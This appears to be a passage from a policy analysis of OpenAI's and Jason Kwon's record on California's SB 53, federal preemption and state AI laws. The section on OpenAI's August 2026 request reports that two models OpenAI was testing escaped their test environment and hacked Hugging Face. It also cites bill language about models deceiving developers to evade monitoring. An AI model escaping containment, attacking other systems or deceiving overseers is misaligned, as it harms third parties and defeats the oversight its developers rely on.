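Calvin's other accusation concerned the lawsuit between OpenAI and Elon Musk, a co-founder who had become a competitor. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments against OpenAI's restructuring. In August 2025, while the legislature was debating SB 53, OpenAI served subpoenas on both Encode and Calvin, according to *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025).

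Request no. 7 was for "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including any about Musk's involvement. Kwon published the requests himself. He told critics that "all" was standard language, which lawyers on each side negotiate down. He also said the rest of the text made clear that the concern was possible links to Musk.

He is right that "all" is common in subpoenas, but the problem was the scope of request no. 7. Request no. 1 also began with "all", but it covered only Musk's involvement in founding Encode, so OpenAI's lawyers evidently knew how to write a request about Musk alone. Request no. 7 had no such limit. Musk came after the word "including", so documents about him were only part of what OpenAI wanted.

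This makes it harder to accept Kwon's statement that the matter was "not about opposition to regulation or SB53". It doesn't prove that OpenAI opposed the bill, since a company could investigate the funding of a campaign whose goal it shared. But in the same post, Kwon wrote that OpenAI had been asking who funded Encode's work on "both this lawsuit and SB53", so the campaign for the bill was part of what the company was investigating, even if Musk was the reason. Encode objected and handed over no private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied.

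### "Did not oppose", "supported" and "opposed"

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that the company wanted the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

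In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI disclosed this, though SB 53 didn't require it to. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death, bodily injury, or a catastrophe on the scale the law defines.

The July 2025 version of the bill was broader. Damage to "money or property" was enough, and the bill covered any model that deceived its developer to get around monitoring. The final law covers such deception only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. The earlier wording might have covered the Hugging Face hack. Lehane hadn't asked for either change in his letter, but if California had granted what he did ask for, OpenAI would not have had to report the hack under either version.

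By September 2026, OpenAI was describing its record more favorably. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company "has supported" SB 53. He admitted that it had previously declined to endorse some of the bills it now backed, but he was referring to four other California bills. His claim of support is fair for August 2026, when OpenAI was asking for a tougher law, but not for 2025, when Anthropic registered its support and OpenAI did not.

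Kwon's statement that OpenAI "did not oppose" SB 53 is formally accurate, but misleading without mention of the company's 2025 letter. Constantin's "opposed" and "fought" come closer to describing the letter's effect, but they suggest a campaign to defeat the bill, and OpenAI neither registered against it nor asked for a veto in the letter. It is more precise to say that OpenAI sought an exemption from SB 53 for which it would itself have qualified. Lehane made that request, and as far as the public record shows, Kwon's part was to defend it afterwards as "harmonization".

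## OpenAI's preemption proposals and how far they speak for Kwon

Lehane asked the Trump administration for protection from state laws five months before he asked Newsom to excuse companies like OpenAI from California's rules. On 13 March 2025, he sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy OpenAI's suggestions for the president's AI Action Plan (Lehane 2025). The first section is headed "Preemption: Ensuring the Freedom to Innovate". Lehane, then vice president for global affairs, signed the submission, but Kwon did not.

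### Voluntary testing in exchange for relief

Lehane proposed that AI companies work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", for instance by letting agencies test their models. The Commerce Department would run the program, perhaps through a reworked AI Safety Institute. In return for taking part, companies would get classified information about threats, an easier path to government contracts, and "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security".

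Lehane justified this with the "781 and counting" AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. That count included AI bills on every subject, while the preemption clause covered only rules on frontier model security, so a law on deepfakes or biased hiring software would have survived. His one example was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025), a commentary sympathetic to the idea, pointed out that federal preemption could eliminate all the pending bills "instantly". That is true of preemption in general, but Lehane asked for much less. He encouraged the misreading, though, by offering companies "relief" from all 781 bills.

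Lehane also argued that state laws would help China, because states can enforce them more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. This argument has some merit, but a binding federal law would have the same drawback. The argument therefore applies to any regulation of American developers, yet OpenAI now wants Congress to regulate them.

The White House couldn't have granted the main request by itself. In footnote 5, Lehane acknowledged that preemption "will require an act of Congress".

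Dean Ball, then at the libertarian Mercatus Center, told a reporter that the proposal "confuses me a little bit". The difficulty, the reporter explained, was that OpenAI hadn't offered a national framework to replace the state laws. Lehane called his program a framework, but joining would have been voluntary, and a company that joined would have escaped state rules on frontier safety without taking on any binding federal safety duties.

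Ball soon became a senior policy adviser at the office that had received the submission. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI to lead Strategic Futures, a new team working on frontier policy and the company's internal governance (Axios, *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*). In a statement welcoming him, Kwon said "We won't always agree on everything, which is a good thing", and that Ball would "pressure-test and shape our thinking". Kwon didn't mention preemption. There is little reason to read the hiring as a concession to Ball's old criticism, especially since OpenAI had published a much fuller federal plan earlier that month.

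### The moratorium and the executive order

On 8 May 2025, Altman told the Senate Commerce Committee that complying with fifty different sets of rules would be very difficult, and he favored a single, light-touch federal framework. He also warned against requiring government approval before companies release powerful models, although two years earlier he had proposed an agency to license them. His new position was close to Lehane's submission, but he was discussing federal policy broadly and did not defend the specific trade it proposed.

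Later that month, the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws. Unlike OpenAI's March proposal, the moratorium wasn't limited to frontier safety and wouldn't have required companies to cooperate with federal testers to benefit. The Senate removed it on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The margin exaggerates how many senators opposed preemption. Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn collapsed. But the vote showed that Congress wouldn't block state laws that summer without putting something in their place.

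President Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and declare states with such laws ineligible for certain federal broadband money. The Federal Communications Commission was then to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws.

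National Law Review pointed out that OpenAI's own footnote was a problem for this plan. A president can't cancel a state law by order, and an agency can override one only with power from Congress. By 22 June 2026, Commerce still hadn't published its list of state laws or the funding notice, and the communications commission was waiting for the list, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

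### Reverse federalism

With Congress deadlocked, OpenAI turned to the states. Lehane called the new strategy "reverse federalism," in which large states would pass matching safety laws that Congress could later turn into a national standard. He told Politico that the aim was for big states to "mirror each other" and so create a standard in practice (*Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*).

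His stated reason was that California and New York were going to regulate anyway, so the question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. He modeled the plan on data privacy, where industry lobbyists had helped secure nearly identical laws in many states while Congress passed nothing. Privacy advocates widely saw those laws as gifts to the industry, partly because people couldn't sue over violations. Lehane replied that OpenAI was asking for relatively strong rules this time.

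The best evidence in Kwon's favor is OpenAI's endorsement of Illinois's SB 315, which requires outside audits as well as disclosure and reporting like that required in California and New York. Calvin, who had accused OpenAI of trying to gut California's SB 53, told Politico that he would have expected the company to push to leave the audits out. He called the endorsement "more like a deliberate reset" but still held that OpenAI had weakened the California and New York laws. Newsom's spokesperson denied that any one company had engineered the governor's decisions.

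Reverse federalism also weakens one argument for preemption, since a company faces much less of a patchwork if the large states have nearly the same law. Lehane answered that states might not stay aligned. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (July 2026) warned of "policy creep" and said that states should not have to manage major national security risks or run highly technical reviews. Kwon had argued much the same about national security in his 2024 letter.

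### Binding federal rules in 2026

On 2 June 2026, OpenAI set out what it wanted Congress to do with those state laws. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the company asked for a federal law that would require frontier developers to:

- test for severe risks, adopt safeguards, and publish their safety frameworks and results;
- hire an independent auditor every year and report critical safety incidents;
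- protect unreleased models from theft and whistleblowers from retaliation.

Companies that broke the rules would face "enforceable consequences". OpenAI also opposed blanket protection from liability, though in March 2025 it had asked for liability protections for companies that joined its voluntary program.

Once CAISI had enough staff and computing power, the most capable models would have to go through its tests before public release. CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. A developer could therefore legally release a model that had done badly on the tests, as long as it published the findings and its response. This testing requirement is much weaker than the licensing Altman had proposed in 2023.

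OpenAI wrote that, with this framework in place, policymakers should "preempt state laws that seek to regulate the same frontier safety risks". States would keep areas such as youth protection, energy and environmental policy, and AI education. This largely answers the 2025 objection, because federal duties would now replace the state ones. But under this wording, Congress could override a state law that addressed the same risk even if federal law imposed no similar duty. If Congress required audits but not, say, public reports on internal models, California could lose its own rule on those reports with no federal rule to replace it.

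Lehane took up the subject again on 9 September, asking for mandatory national rules and saying that states should keep acting until Congress did. He endorsed four California bills, which had passed the legislature and were waiting for Newsom's decision:

- SB 813, on designating independent organizations to assess AI risks;
- AB 1405, on registration and independence rules for AI auditors;
- SB 1119, on protecting children who use companion chatbots;
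- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic genes.

SB 1119 falls clearly within what the June blueprint leaves to the states, but SB 813 doesn't, because OpenAI wants CAISI to certify assessors nationally, and Lehane said that he would prefer a federal requirement. OpenAI was therefore backing at least one state bill that its own federal plan might later override. That is consistent if the bill is a stopgap, as Lehane presented it.

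Lehane referred readers to the June blueprint in both the July and September posts, which suggests that OpenAI had not dropped the idea of preemption, although he didn't use the word in either post.

OpenAI's main proposals changed as follows:

| Proposal | Is the federal duty binding? | What may states still require? |
|---|---|---|
| Submission, March 2025 | No, companies choose whether to join | Frontier safety rules only for companies that don't join; rules on other subjects |
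| Reverse federalism, May 2026 | There is none yet | Matching laws on disclosure, incidents and audits |
| Blueprint, June 2026 | Yes | Nothing on the same frontier risks; rules on youth protection, energy, education and similar areas |
| Post, September 2026 | Yes | Frontier safety rules until Congress acts; no new limits stated for afterwards |

OpenAI proposed a voluntary federal program in March 2025 and a mandatory one in June 2026. Its position on state regulation changed less. Both times, it wanted Congress to stop states from regulating frontier safety, at least for companies covered by the federal arrangement.

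### Preemption in Congress

The most detailed House proposal came two days after the blueprint. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft to get comments before formally introducing it, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026).

A draft House bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The ban would probably cover SB 53, since that law regulates the companies that develop frontier models.

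The draft is in some ways tougher on companies than OpenAI's blueprint. It would require two audits a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), while OpenAI proposed one. Its preemption would also expire, and OpenAI's proposal had no end date. But its ban on laws about model *development* could reach beyond the severe risks that OpenAI wanted to make a federal matter.

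House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lehane was more favorable in his July post but stopped short of a full endorsement. He called the work "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions were worthy of support.

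Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September. Lehane wanted Congress to act before it adjourned, and any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. In late October, supporters of preemption were still running advertisements for a national law, and the state laws remained in force.

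### Brockman's super PAC

Some of that advertising has made OpenAI's support for state laws harder to believe. Greg Brockman, the company's president, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections). *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation* (Rozen, 2026) reports that an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, runs advertisements calling on Congress to set a national standard instead of letting states make their own rules. Leading the Future was spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. One of its candidates, Andy Barr of Kentucky, supports a federal law that would block state AI rules.

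The sharpest conflict is over New York's RAISE Act. OpenAI counts it among the laws it has supported, but Leading the Future and its network spent well over $1 million against the House campaign of the act's lead sponsor, Politico reported.

Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a rival political group, accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation" while funding a super PAC to defeat candidates who support it. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, argued that OpenAI's seemingly contradictory positions are consistent once one asks "who holds the pen", because the company accepts federal or state rules if it can help write them.

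Stan has a point, since Lehane told Politico that he was trying to shape what the states passed. But nearly every company tries to influence the laws that apply to it, so it is more useful to ask whether OpenAI accepts duties it would rather avoid. The audits in Illinois are at least some evidence that it does. OpenAI can also consistently support state laws now and a federal law that replaces them later. It is harder to reconcile supporting a state law with spending money to defeat its author.

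OpenAI replied that the Brockmans had donated in a personal capacity and that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, told Rozen that the group wanted a "strong, responsible national regulatory AI framework". Brockman wrote in 2025 that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation".

In June 2026, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he felt "terrible" about how much of a distraction Leading the Future had become and that he had no plans to give more, although the group had announced a second $25 million from the couple. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes the message, which The New York Times obtained. Meanwhile, some employees had decided to pool more than $200,000 for Guardrails Alliance.

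This makes it reasonable to distinguish the super PAC's views from OpenAI's, though the two are less separate than the company suggested, because OpenAI's president was a major donor. There is even less reason to attribute the super PAC's views to Kwon, who has no reported connection with the group.

### How much of this is Kwon's view?

Non-exhaustive searches found no statement by Kwon on federal preemption, the 2025 moratorium or OpenAI's change of position in 2026. He may have spoken about these at an event that nobody transcribed. The case for attributing the proposals to him therefore depends on his job and on how well they match what he had already signed.

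OpenAI's March 2025 submission matches Kwon's 2024 letter well. Lehane's one example of a law to preempt was SB 1047, the bill Kwon had opposed seven months earlier. Both men also treated frontier safety as a federal matter and left states more room elsewhere. Since Kwon oversees policy, he very probably knew about the submission, and it's hard to imagine OpenAI sending it over his strong objection. But someone who agreed with all of the 2024 letter could still have thought that a request to override state laws went too far or was a political mistake.

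Kwon's job overseeing policy is evidence only that he was willing to work for a company that made these proposals, not that he agreed with them. If the job made the March 2025 submission his view, it would also make the June 2026 blueprint his view, and the two differ on whether federal rules should be binding. He might have changed his mind along with the company, argued for the blueprint all along, or disliked both.

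His silence is about as uninformative, because executives rarely contradict their employer in public and it was usually Lehane who spoke on the subject. Kwon did defend the company publicly over SB 53 in October 2025, which is slightly more informative because it shows he was willing to enter a dispute about state law. Even then, he spoke of harmonization and didn't call for preemption.

### Kwon in Seoul

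Kwon did comment on South Korea's binding national AI law in September 2025. The country had passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, to take effect in January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*. The detailed rules under the act were late. When OpenAI opened its Korean office on 10 September, Kwon played down concerns about the delay and said the company saw itself as the government's partner, according to Yoo (2025) in *OpenAI opens South Korea office, sees more partnerships despite sovereign AI drive*.

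Kwon evidently didn't use the occasion to attack the Korean law. This is mild evidence that he could accept binding national rules, but an executive opening an office in Seoul has good reason to be polite about Korean legislation. His remarks also have little bearing on preemption, because South Korea has no states with lawmaking powers like California's for a national law to override.

A week later, at a privacy conference in Seoul, Kwon himself asked for new legislation. According to Asia Business Daily's *Jason Kwon, OpenAI CSO, Delivers Keynote at GPA on the 17th*, he wanted an "AI privilege" to protect people's conversations with AI much as the law protects what they tell a doctor or lawyer. So he doesn't object to binding law on AI as such, but the privilege would mainly restrict litigants and governments that want to see users' chats. It would also have suited OpenAI, which was then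 under a court order to preserve such chats for a copyright case.
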